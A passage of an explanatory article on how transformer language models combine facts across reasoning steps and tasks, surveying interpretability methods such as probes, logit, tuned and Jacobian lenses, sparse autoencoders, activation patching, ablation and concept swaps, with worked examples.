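# How transformer language models combine information across reasoning steps and across tasks

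## What does it mean for a language model to combine information?

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. In learning to predict text, a transformer picks up a great many facts, and it can often supply one when asked directly. But many prompts require it to chain two facts together, recall a fact and then do a calculation, or say in Hebrew something it learned in English. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, want to know how models combine information in these cases, and whether a model uses the same internal parts and concepts for different kinds of prompts.

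*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is "8". Most people would reach it by thinking of a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Whether a transformer does anything similar depends on what its parts can do.

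### Inside a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. If every word of the spider prompt is one token, the prompt becomes eleven vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each position the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

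The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes a result from the residual stream and adds it back in. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the prediction. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and the numerical state of any part of the network during that run is called an activation.

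A layer has two halves. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Leaving out some normalisation, a head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

$x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ selects what to take from it, the weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much to take, and $W_O$ determines how the result is written to the stream at position $i$. The weights come from a learned comparison between the vectors at the two positions, and they sum to one. For example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "webs" and copy whatever information about the animal the stream holds there. Each head handles only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can work in parallel without interfering with each other.

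The other half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in these blocks. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) uses fact-editing methods based on evidence that the middle MLP layers act as an associative memory, which takes in a subject and returns a fact about it.

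Layers only add to the residual stream, so a result stays there until a later layer cancels it. Layer 30 can therefore use a concept that layer 5 wrote, without the layers in between having to pass it along.

### Which way information can travel

Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward to later positions. Layer 21 can use what layer 20 computed at the same position or an earlier one, but layer 5 can't use layer 20's output at any position. The stream at "animal" contains nothing about webs at any layer, because "webs" comes later in the sentence.

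The ordinary way around this is to write something down. When the model produces a token, that token joins the input, gets a position of its own, and enters at the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer, and that written text therefore serves the model as working memory. If the model writes "spider" before it answers, every layer gets a chance to work on that word from scratch. Intermediate text of this kind is a chain of thought. It is a narrow channel, though. A vector of thousands of numbers goes in at the top, and a single choice from the vocabulary comes out. (Some experimental designs, such as recurrent-depth models, loop activations through layers again without writing anything.)

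Reasoning that stays in the activations is latent reasoning, or implicit reasoning in some of the literature. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe written and latent reasoning with one formula:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

Given an input $x$, the model $\pi_\theta$ produces a trace of $M$ intermediate steps $z_{1:M}$, then an answer $a$ that depends on both the input and the trace. Each step can be a string of words, a hidden state, or the output of a layer. The reasoning is explicit if the model outputs the trace as text, and latent if it outputs only the answer.

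### Two lookups, and a way to skip one

The spider prompt is a two-hop question, meaning the model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) writes the two facts as triplets, $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$ and $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$, where each $e$ is an entity and each $r$ a relation. The answer is then $r_2(r_1(e_1))$. In the spider prompt, $e_1$ is webs, $r_1$ is "the animal that spins", $r_2$ is "the number of legs on", and $e_3$ is 8. The unstated middle term $e_2$, spider, is called the bridge entity.

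The description of the animal is complete only at "webs", so that is the natural place to look up "spider", and the answer has to be ready at "is". The architecture also allows the model to do both lookups at "webs" and copy "8" to "is", because by "webs" it has already processed "the number of legs on". The order of the lookups across layers is much less flexible, because a lookup that uses "spider" has to happen in a higher layer than the one that produced "spider".

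Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found roughly this arrangement with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied activations from these prompts into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the activations encode. In LLaMA 2 13B, a 40-layer model from Meta, the bridge entity (here "John Lennon") first became readable at the word "Imagine" at about layer 8 on average, and the answer ("Yoko Ono") at the last token at about layer 17. Those averages cover only the cases where the method found the name. Among prompts the model answered correctly, the method recovered the bridge entity at the first of these positions only 49% of the time. In the rest, either the method missed it or the model reached the answer another way.

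Word order also matters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines prompts where the second relation comes after the first, the reverse of the spider prompt. In these prompts, the bridge entity is strongly readable at the first relation by layer 5, and the final answer becomes more readable at the second relation in higher layers.

A model can also get the answer right without the middle step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) call it a shortcut when a model can answer correctly from only part of the question. Their example prompt asks where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and ends in "the country of". The model should first work out that the year is 1984. But it could skip that step if it had often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States"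 together in training, or if it simply favoured "United States" after "the country of". They judged 85% of the queries in one earlier test set to be prone to shortcuts.

The spider prompt seems vulnerable to both problems. Text about webs often mentions eight legs, and "the number of legs on the animal" leaves very few plausible answers. Biran and colleagues tried to screen out such cases by deleting part of each prompt and dropping any prompt that the model still got right. For the spider prompt, the shortened version would be "The number of legs on the animal that spins is". If the model still produces "8", its success on the full prompt is little evidence that it combined information. Yang, Kassner and colleagues object that this screening overlooks associations between the subject and the answer. That seems a fair objection, since a garbled prompt like "The spouse of Imagine is" may fail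 to trigger an association that the full sentence does.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a model to combine several routes at once, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. There is at least some evidence of multi-hop reasoning for the spider prompt, because replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

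### What counts as a step, and what counts as a task

A step is an intermediate result that later computation uses. It is not the same as a layer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes research in which even a single-fact query, which counts as one lookup under this definition, went through four stages in different layers.

The number of steps also depends on what the model has stored. "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" takes three steps if the model computes 21, then 42, then 49, but only one if it has memorised the answer. The spider prompt is a two-step question only for a model that hasn't stored "web-spinning animals have eight legs" as a single fact.

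A task is an operation that a family of prompts requires, whatever the particular inputs. Adding two numbers is a task. Naming a country's capital and naming its language are different tasks, even when the country is the same. Researchers draw the boundaries between tasks to suit their experiments. Some count easy and hard science questions as two tasks, and studies of multilingual models compare the same question in French and in Russian. Any measure of how much two tasks share depends partly on how different the chosen tasks are.

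### Three kinds of sharing

When people claim that tasks "share" something inside a model, they can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the model uses the same components (attention heads or whole MLP blocks) for different tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks. The tasks included addition and indirect-object identification, which means finishing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The sets of components overlapped heavily, even between unrelated tasks. On average, disabling a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's set did, depending on how the components were chosen.

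Addition and drink-giving can use the same MLP block without having a concept in common, because a block contains thousands of neurons. When Li and Subramani repeated the exercise with individual neurons, the sets overlapped only between closely related tasks. The overlap in blocks also isn't evidence that the model's answers to the two tasks agree, since a sum can't contradict an answer about who got the drink.

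A different claim is that two tasks use the same representation of a concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example, using prompts that included "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The same change was made to the activations in each prompt, swapping the direction for "France" with the direction for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent, so the computations of capitals and languages both took their input from the same direction. However, across sixteen operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic version of the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials.

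Two tasks can rely on different mechanisms, so one may use a representation that the other does not use, even when it is present in both. In another experiment from the same study, Claude read passages without being told what language they were in. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" could be read from the activations whichever task followed. When the researchers replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

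The remaining claim is that a model's answers agree when different tasks require the same knowledge. This claim is about behaviour, so it can be tested using only the model's answers. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, takes the questions a model answers correctly in at least one of two languages and measures the share it answers correctly in both. That share was below half even for the best models tested.

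A model can give the same answer in two languages without a shared representation, because it may store a separate copy of the fact for each language. Ifergan and colleagues tested for this by editing a model so that it gave a chosen wrong answer in one language, then asking the same question in another. If both languages use one stored fact, the error should appear in both. When BLOOM, a multilingual model, answered correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but edits carried over only 8.4% of the time.

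An edit that fails to carry over is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because it might have damaged only the path from Russian words to the fact and left a shared store intact. Still, three editing methods gave strongly correlated results, so the gap probably isn't specific to one method. The study also found the opposite mismatch, where languages in Cyrillic script shared representations more with each other than with languages in Latin script, but the model's answers agreed less within Cyrillic than across the two scripts.

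Matching answers don't guarantee that the model used the same components either. A model might answer "8" both to the web prompt and to "The number of legs on a spider is". It could have found "spider" from the web prompt and reused the same fact, or it could have a separate association from webs to eight, in neurons that the direct question doesn't use. Pan and colleagues describe research that attributed failures of fact editing to neurons like these, which link the start of a chain directly to its end. In a model with such neurons, the web prompt would still produce "8" after someone edited the spider's leg count to six.

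## How do researchers find what a model represents and whether it uses it?

The numbers in the residual stream are unlabeled, so researchers cannot look up an entry for "spider". In many experiments, a concept behaves roughly like a direction, a fixed pattern across many entries that can be more or less strongly present in an activation. Researchers who know the direction for "spider" can measure its strength in an activation. To learn whether the model uses it, they have to change that strength and see whether the answer changes.

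Researchers can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. They can test whether it uses the information by changing the activations, but this can produce effects that never occur in the unmodified network.

### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to activations. To test whether a layer represents the language of a passage, the researcher collects activations from Spanish and French passages, then fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

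$$p(\text{Spanish}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the Spanish activations $h$ and close to 0 for the French ones. If the probe also works on new passages, the layer carries the language in some form.

Researchers can also find a direction for a concept by averaging activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues wanted a direction for each unstated middle answer in a set of two-hop questions. For "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at China with different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the middle answers. The clues need to vary because if every China prompt mentioned pandas, the resulting direction would partly represent pandas.

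A probe needs labelled examples for each concept, so it can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A bigger problem is that it can decode information the model never uses. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it looks up many facts about Jordan at his surname, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before it reaches the words that show which fact is relevant. A probe for "Chicago" could work perfectly at that position, even though "Chicago" plays no part in producing the answer.

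### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The model's output matrix already has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens borrows it, and applies the model's last step to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before $W_U$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

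*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around the middle of the network, the lens gives generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

A middle layer may store "spider" along a different direction from the one the output matrix uses. The logit lens then returns meaningless output, even if the layer represents the concept. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work that found the logit lens biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers, and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

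The tuned lens is meant to fix this with training. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ so that reading $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ through the output matrix matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicts that output very well, which makes it less useful for studying the intermediate steps. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model had to work out that a planet was Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" above "Mars" from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

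This follows from the training. If an activation that contains "Mars" and "colour" usually leads to "red", the best predictor converts those two concepts directly into "red", doing some of the computation that the later layers have yet to do. In the earliest layers, the predictor hardly uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its advantage over the logit lens there came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every input.

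### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also puts a matrix between the activation and the output step, but nobody trains that matrix to predict anything. It comes from derivatives. A small nudge to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. The derivative, or Jacobian, describes this shift. Averaging it over prompts, starting positions $t$, and positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards gives one matrix per layer:

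$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens, but ten were enough to outperform the other two lenses.

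The averaging separates a concept from how the model uses it on one prompt. Suppose that on the leg-counting prompt, a nudge along a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 and the score of "eight" by 1. On 99 unrelated prompts, the same nudge raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 and doesn't change the score of "eight". Using only the derivative from the first prompt, we would label the direction "eight". The average over all 100 prompts is 0.2 for "spider" and 0.01 for "eight", so we label it "spider".

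Nanda gives a related reason why derivatives skip ahead less than a trained predictor. A trained predictor learns what usually follows when the model represents basketball, including what later layers would compute. A derivative measures how the output changes when that representation is made slightly stronger on an arbitrary prompt, and such a small change isn't enough to trigger the later computation. He also points out that a concept is often a poor guess for the next word but a good guess for a later one. In the paper's tests, the versions of the J-lens that used only one output position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

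The average has odd properties, however. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any single one of them. They work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one, the size of its effect in the lens is a product of three numbers:

$$\lVert J_\ell\, v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

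The first, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, and $\rho_c$ is high if it stays the same from one context to another. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens can't detect the direction, however much the model relies on it. None of the three numbers depends on how much the activations vary along $v$, so a strong J-lens direction may account for little of what is in the residual stream.

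On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens in *J-Space* does better than the logit lens. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the readout shifts to "legs" and "claws". This is only one prompt, though, and the author presumably picked it because it worked. Gurnee and colleagues compared methods more systematically on six kinds of prompt where they knew the intermediate concept in advance, and the J-lens recovered it most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and much larger on prompts about rhymes, typos, translation and the order of arithmetic operations.

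Independent results are mixed. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested both lenses on written chess reasoning. At layer 28, the J-lens recovered the piece the model was about to mention about 94% of the time, against roughly 0% for the logit lens. The comparison somewhat favors the J-lens, because the study had first searched for layers where the J-lens worked and the logit lens still did worse. Nanda and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They reproduced the results on translation and typos but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in their setup or because the model is weaker. On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step.

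*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. But the post scored how well each lens predicted the words that came next, and the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction in the original paper too. Neither test measured whether the lens could find an unstated intermediate, so the result is weak evidence about that, though it does suggest that nobody should assume the J-lens works on small, old models.

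### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can only identify concepts expressed as a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in material a model reads) appears as two separate words. On multi-hop prompts, the lens gets sharply worse as the middle answer grows from one token to four.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the template lens. They had Claude write passages for each of about 12,700 words, with each passage ending just before its word would appear. They then averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed

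$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say the word from contexts where it isn't. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven inside a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the model's answer for his nationality went from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the first fragments of the two names didn't achieve that. The method has some of the tuned lens's problems, since it too relies on correlations.

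A ranked list of concepts also doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could be the readout for either "dog bites man" or "man bites dog". *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-lens directions carry information about who did what to whom, and found no sign that models use them to assign roles. Pushing along the same directions did affect the output about roles in two of the three models. The directions can therefore influence a model's statements about roles even if the model doesn't use them to keep track of those roles.

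### J-space and sparse features

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. To be more selective, Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of points that a small number $k$ of J-lens vectors can produce when added with weights of zero or more. They usually set $k$ to at most 25. In three dimensions with $k = 2$, each pair of vectors would span a flat wedge, and J-space would be all those wedges together, which would leave out most points in the space.

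The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest is its non-J-space component. An algorithm approximates the J-space component by choosing vectors one at a time. In the models studied, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

Sparse features drop the tie to the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for finding them, is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

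$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0$$

Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number or size of the active $f_i$. Researchers don't have to propose features in advance, and a feature can represent something with no convenient name. But training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, and researchers must then work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. Those texts show when a feature is active, but not what later layers do with it.

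Some methods have a model describe an activation in sentences, as Biran and colleagues did when they looked for "John Lennon" in LLaMA 2. These descriptions can express whole phrases and relations, but they take more compute to produce and may include things that weren't in the activation.

### Replacing and removing parts of the network

None of this shows what the model uses on a given prompt. For that, researchers have to interfere with it.

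In activation patching, researchers run two prompts that differ in some way, such as the spider prompt and "The number of legs on the animal that barks is". They save the activations from the second run, then repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model is now more likely to answer "4", that component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The result shows where this information is in the network, but not what it is. It could be "dog", "four", or just the fact that the sentence is about barking.

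Path patching narrows this to one connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a later component B contains the output $a$ of an earlier component A as one of its terms. Researchers can give B the altered input

$$x_B' = x_B - a + a'$$

where $a'$ is A's output in the other run, while every other component still receives the original. Any change in the answer must then have travelled from A through B.

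The cost adds up quickly. The largest model that Li and Subramani studied has 1,188 components, so patching each of them on a thousand examples takes over a million forward passes, and there are up to about 700,000 pairs of components to test for paths. Attribution methods estimate the effects from gradients instead. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output score. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the two inputs:

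$$\text{score}(a) = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_a L_k$$

$L_k$ is the output score at the $k$-th point on that line. To see why averaging helps, suppose a component outputs a single number, 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the output score equals that number up to a ceiling of 1. Patching in the 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. The score is flat at 3, so the gradient is 0 and the simple estimate predicts no effect. Between 3 and 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the distance and 1 for the last third, so its average is 1/3. The averaged estimate is therefore $(0 - 3) \times 1/3 = -1$, which matches the actual change in the score.

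Attribution methods only estimate which components a model uses for a task, and in real networks their estimates can differ widely. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and another attribution method chose components for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

Attribution graphs apply gradients to sparse features instead of whole components. On a single prompt, the strength of the link from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is roughly

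$$w_{ij} = f_i\,(e_j^\top J\, d_i)$$

where $f_i$ is how active the first feature is, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, $e_j$ is the direction that activates the second feature, and $J$ is the derivative between the two places. The J-lens averages its derivatives over many texts, but an attribution graph uses those from the prompt in question. For the spider prompt, the graph might contain a chain from "webs" to "spider" to "eight". It would not show that the model takes the same route on a differently worded prompt, and it can only include concepts that the dictionary contains.

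Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. Setting a component's output to zero is the bluntest version. To remove only a concept with a direction $d$ of length one, researchers subtract the activation's amount of it, and they can add some instead if they want to inject the concept. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes the two edits as

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

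Almost any network gets worse if it loses enough components. Li and Subramani therefore compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of other components containing the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. They counted only the extra damage as evidence that the chosen components mattered. Zero can also be far from a component's normal activations, so they repeated their experiments with average activations instead and reached the same conclusions.

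Removing a word's direction may also simply stop the model from saying the word. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-lens vectors, they excluded any token among the model's ten most likely next words. Otherwise, the model might have answered wrongly only because they had suppressed the correct answer.

A circuit that passes such tests may not be the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several circuits can account for the same behaviour equally well. Suppose, for example, that two heads each write "spider" to the stream, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only the first head reproduces the answer, and so does a circuit with only the second. Deleting either head from the full model doesn't change the answer. These results give no reason to prefer one circuit over the other, and a paper that reported only the first would describe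 only part of the network's mechanism.

### Swapping one concept for another

A coordinate swap changes one concept into another and leaves everything else in the activation alone. Take an activation with only three numbers, $h = (3, 0.5, 2)$. Let "spider" be the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and "ant" the direction $(0, 1, 0)$. The activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". To exchange them, take away 2.5 units of "spider" and add 2.5 of "ant":

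$$(3,\ 0.5,\ 2) + (-2.5,\ 2.5,\ 0) = (0.5,\ 3,\ 2)$$

The third number, which might hold the sentence's grammar or the question about legs, stays at 2.

Real concept directions are rarely at right angles, so measuring along one picks up some of the other. The general method puts the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V = [v_s\ v_t]$ and finds the amounts $c$ with the pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$:

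$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. When the two directions are distinct, $V^\dagger = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, and this corrects for their overlap.

Suppose "ant" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ instead, which partly overlaps with "spider". The dot products with $h$ are then 3 for "spider" and 2.2 for "ant", which greatly overstates the amount of "ant". The pseudoinverse gives 2.625 and 0.625. Swapping those amounts gives $(2.2, 2.1, 2)$, which contains 2.625 units of "ant". Swapping the dot products instead would give $(2.68, 1.14, 2)$, which still contains more "spider" than "ant".

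This edit changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 legs to 6. A change to the answer that fits the new concept is much better evidence than a wrong answer after an ablation, because random damage would hardly ever produce the correct number of legs for an ant.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. The model may not use the concept, or it may use a direction for it that the J-lens vector only partly matches. Nanda expects errors in J-lens vectors to do more harm in interventions than in readouts, because an edit adds the error to the activation along with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes doubled the strength of the swap to compensate. In the first example above, doubling the change gives $(-2, 5.5, 2)$, with a negative amount of "spider". The model may never encounter a state like that on its own.

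### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Editing a direction can also succeed when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and an example with two numbers is enough to reproduce it.

Imagine an activation made of two numbers. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second number, and a 1 there would push the answer towards "Mary", but it is always 0 on normal prompts. This part of the network therefore has no influence on the answer, and copying the whole activation $(1, 0)$ from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt leaves the answer unchanged.

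Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The "John" activation is $(-1, 0)$, and giving it the "Mary" amount along the diagonal adds $(1, 1)$, which produces $(0, 1)$. The second number becomes nonzero for the first time, and the model outputs "Mary". The edit used a difference that the network ignores to activate a dormant pathway, so the result can wrongly suggest that the researcher has found where the network stores the name.

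This also happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites figures from Makelov and colleagues for the task of finishing a sentence with the right name. Patching one such direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues patched only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, the effect disappeared. In the toy example, that part is the second number, which is 0 on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in any MLP block between two parts of a circuit that pass a feature through the residual stream.

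Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. The toy network can also be described as having two active diagonal directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose effects on the second number always cancel. On that description, the edit changed one of two real pathways and left the other alone. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is compatible with their model of the problem. But patching the whole activation seems a more relevant test of how the network gets its answer on ordinary prompts, and in the example it shows that this part contributes nothing.

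No quick check catches every case. In the example, the misleading edit has length 1.4, which is less than the natural difference of 2 between the two prompts, so checking for unusually large edits would miss it. An effect bigger than that of the whole block is a warning sign but not proof, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a bigger effect than the whole block.

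J-lens swaps seem less prone to the problem than directions that researchers train to change a particular answer, because the J-lens vectors are fixed before the experiment begins. They can still be affected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, whether or not the activations vary much along them. It is reassuring when a different method agrees, as in an arithmetic example where Gurnee and colleagues found that activation patching identified the same layers as the J-lens readouts.

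### Maps that can fit anything

Some researchers start from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, for example that the model first computes a variable "animal" and then uses it to find the number of legs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a set of directions in the model's activations that behaves like this variable. It learns a rotation of the activation such that copying the part assigned to "animal" from one prompt into another changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts.

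A rotation can only pick out directions that already exist in the activation. A model may not store its variables along straight lines, which is a reason to allow curved, non-linear maps too. But in 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. A map that is flexible enough can work like a lookup table. It identifies which prompt an activation came from, computes whatever the hypothesis requires, and returns an activation that leads to the desired answer. All the reasoning then takes place inside the map, so even a perfect match is weak evidence about the network unless the map is restricted.

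### Which methods do best?

For a long time, each new method came with its own tests, which made comparisons difficult. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and five models. One half scores circuit-finding methods by how well circuits of various sizes preserve the model's behaviour. Attribution patching, related methods, and methods that learn a mask over the network's parts did best on this half. The other half tests how well methods find a given variable inside an activation, by checking whether changing it has the expected effect on the answer. DAS did best here, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

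That last result is disappointing, given the effort that goes into training sparse features. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DAS is trained to find the variable in question and an autoencoder isn't. Still, if a researcher already knows which variable to look for, a large dictionary doesn't appear to help much.

A competition later that year used the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose scores were unstable across examples. In the search for variables, non-linear maps produced the large gains. Those gains are hard to interpret after Sutter and colleagues' result, because the maps may have found variables that a rotation misses, or they may have been flexible enough to perform some of the computation themselves. The J-lens is newer than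 both tests, so its comparisons with other methods come mostly from the team that invented it and from replications like Nanda's.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activation carries this information | Whether the model uses it |
| Logit lens | The activation already points towards this word in the output's own coordinates | What earlier layers hold in other coordinates, and whether the model uses the concept |
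| Tuned lens | The final prediction is already predictable from this layer | Which intermediate steps lead to it |
| J-lens | The activation contains a direction that, on average, makes the model likelier to say this word now or later | Use on this prompt, multi-token concepts, and how concepts relate |
| Sparse features | A pattern recurs across many activations | What the pattern means and what later layers do with it |
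| Activation patching | This place carries something that affects the answer | What that something is, and whether other places would do as well |
| Path patching | One component affects the answer through another | What information passes between them |
| EAP-IG and similar methods | These components are good candidates for patching | The true effect, which only real patching can confirm |
| Attribution graph | A plausible chain of features on one prompt | Other prompts, and concepts missing from the dictionary |
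| Ablation, with a random control | The model needs this component or direction for the task | What it contributes, and whether other tasks need it too |
| Coordinate swap | Later layers treat this direction as the concept | Whether a dormant pathway produced the effect, or why a swap failed |
| DAS | Changing these directions changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts | Whether the unmodified model relies on them |
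| Unrestricted non-linear map | Very little, because such a map can fit almost any algorithm | Whether the network or the map does the computation |

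## Does a model answer a two-step question by working out the middle step?

For some questions, a model clearly does work out the middle step. When researchers replaced that step inside a model, the final answer changed to match. But this evidence covers some kinds of question much better than others, and a model that works out the middle step can also have a second way of reaching the answer that skips it.

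### Testing each hop separately

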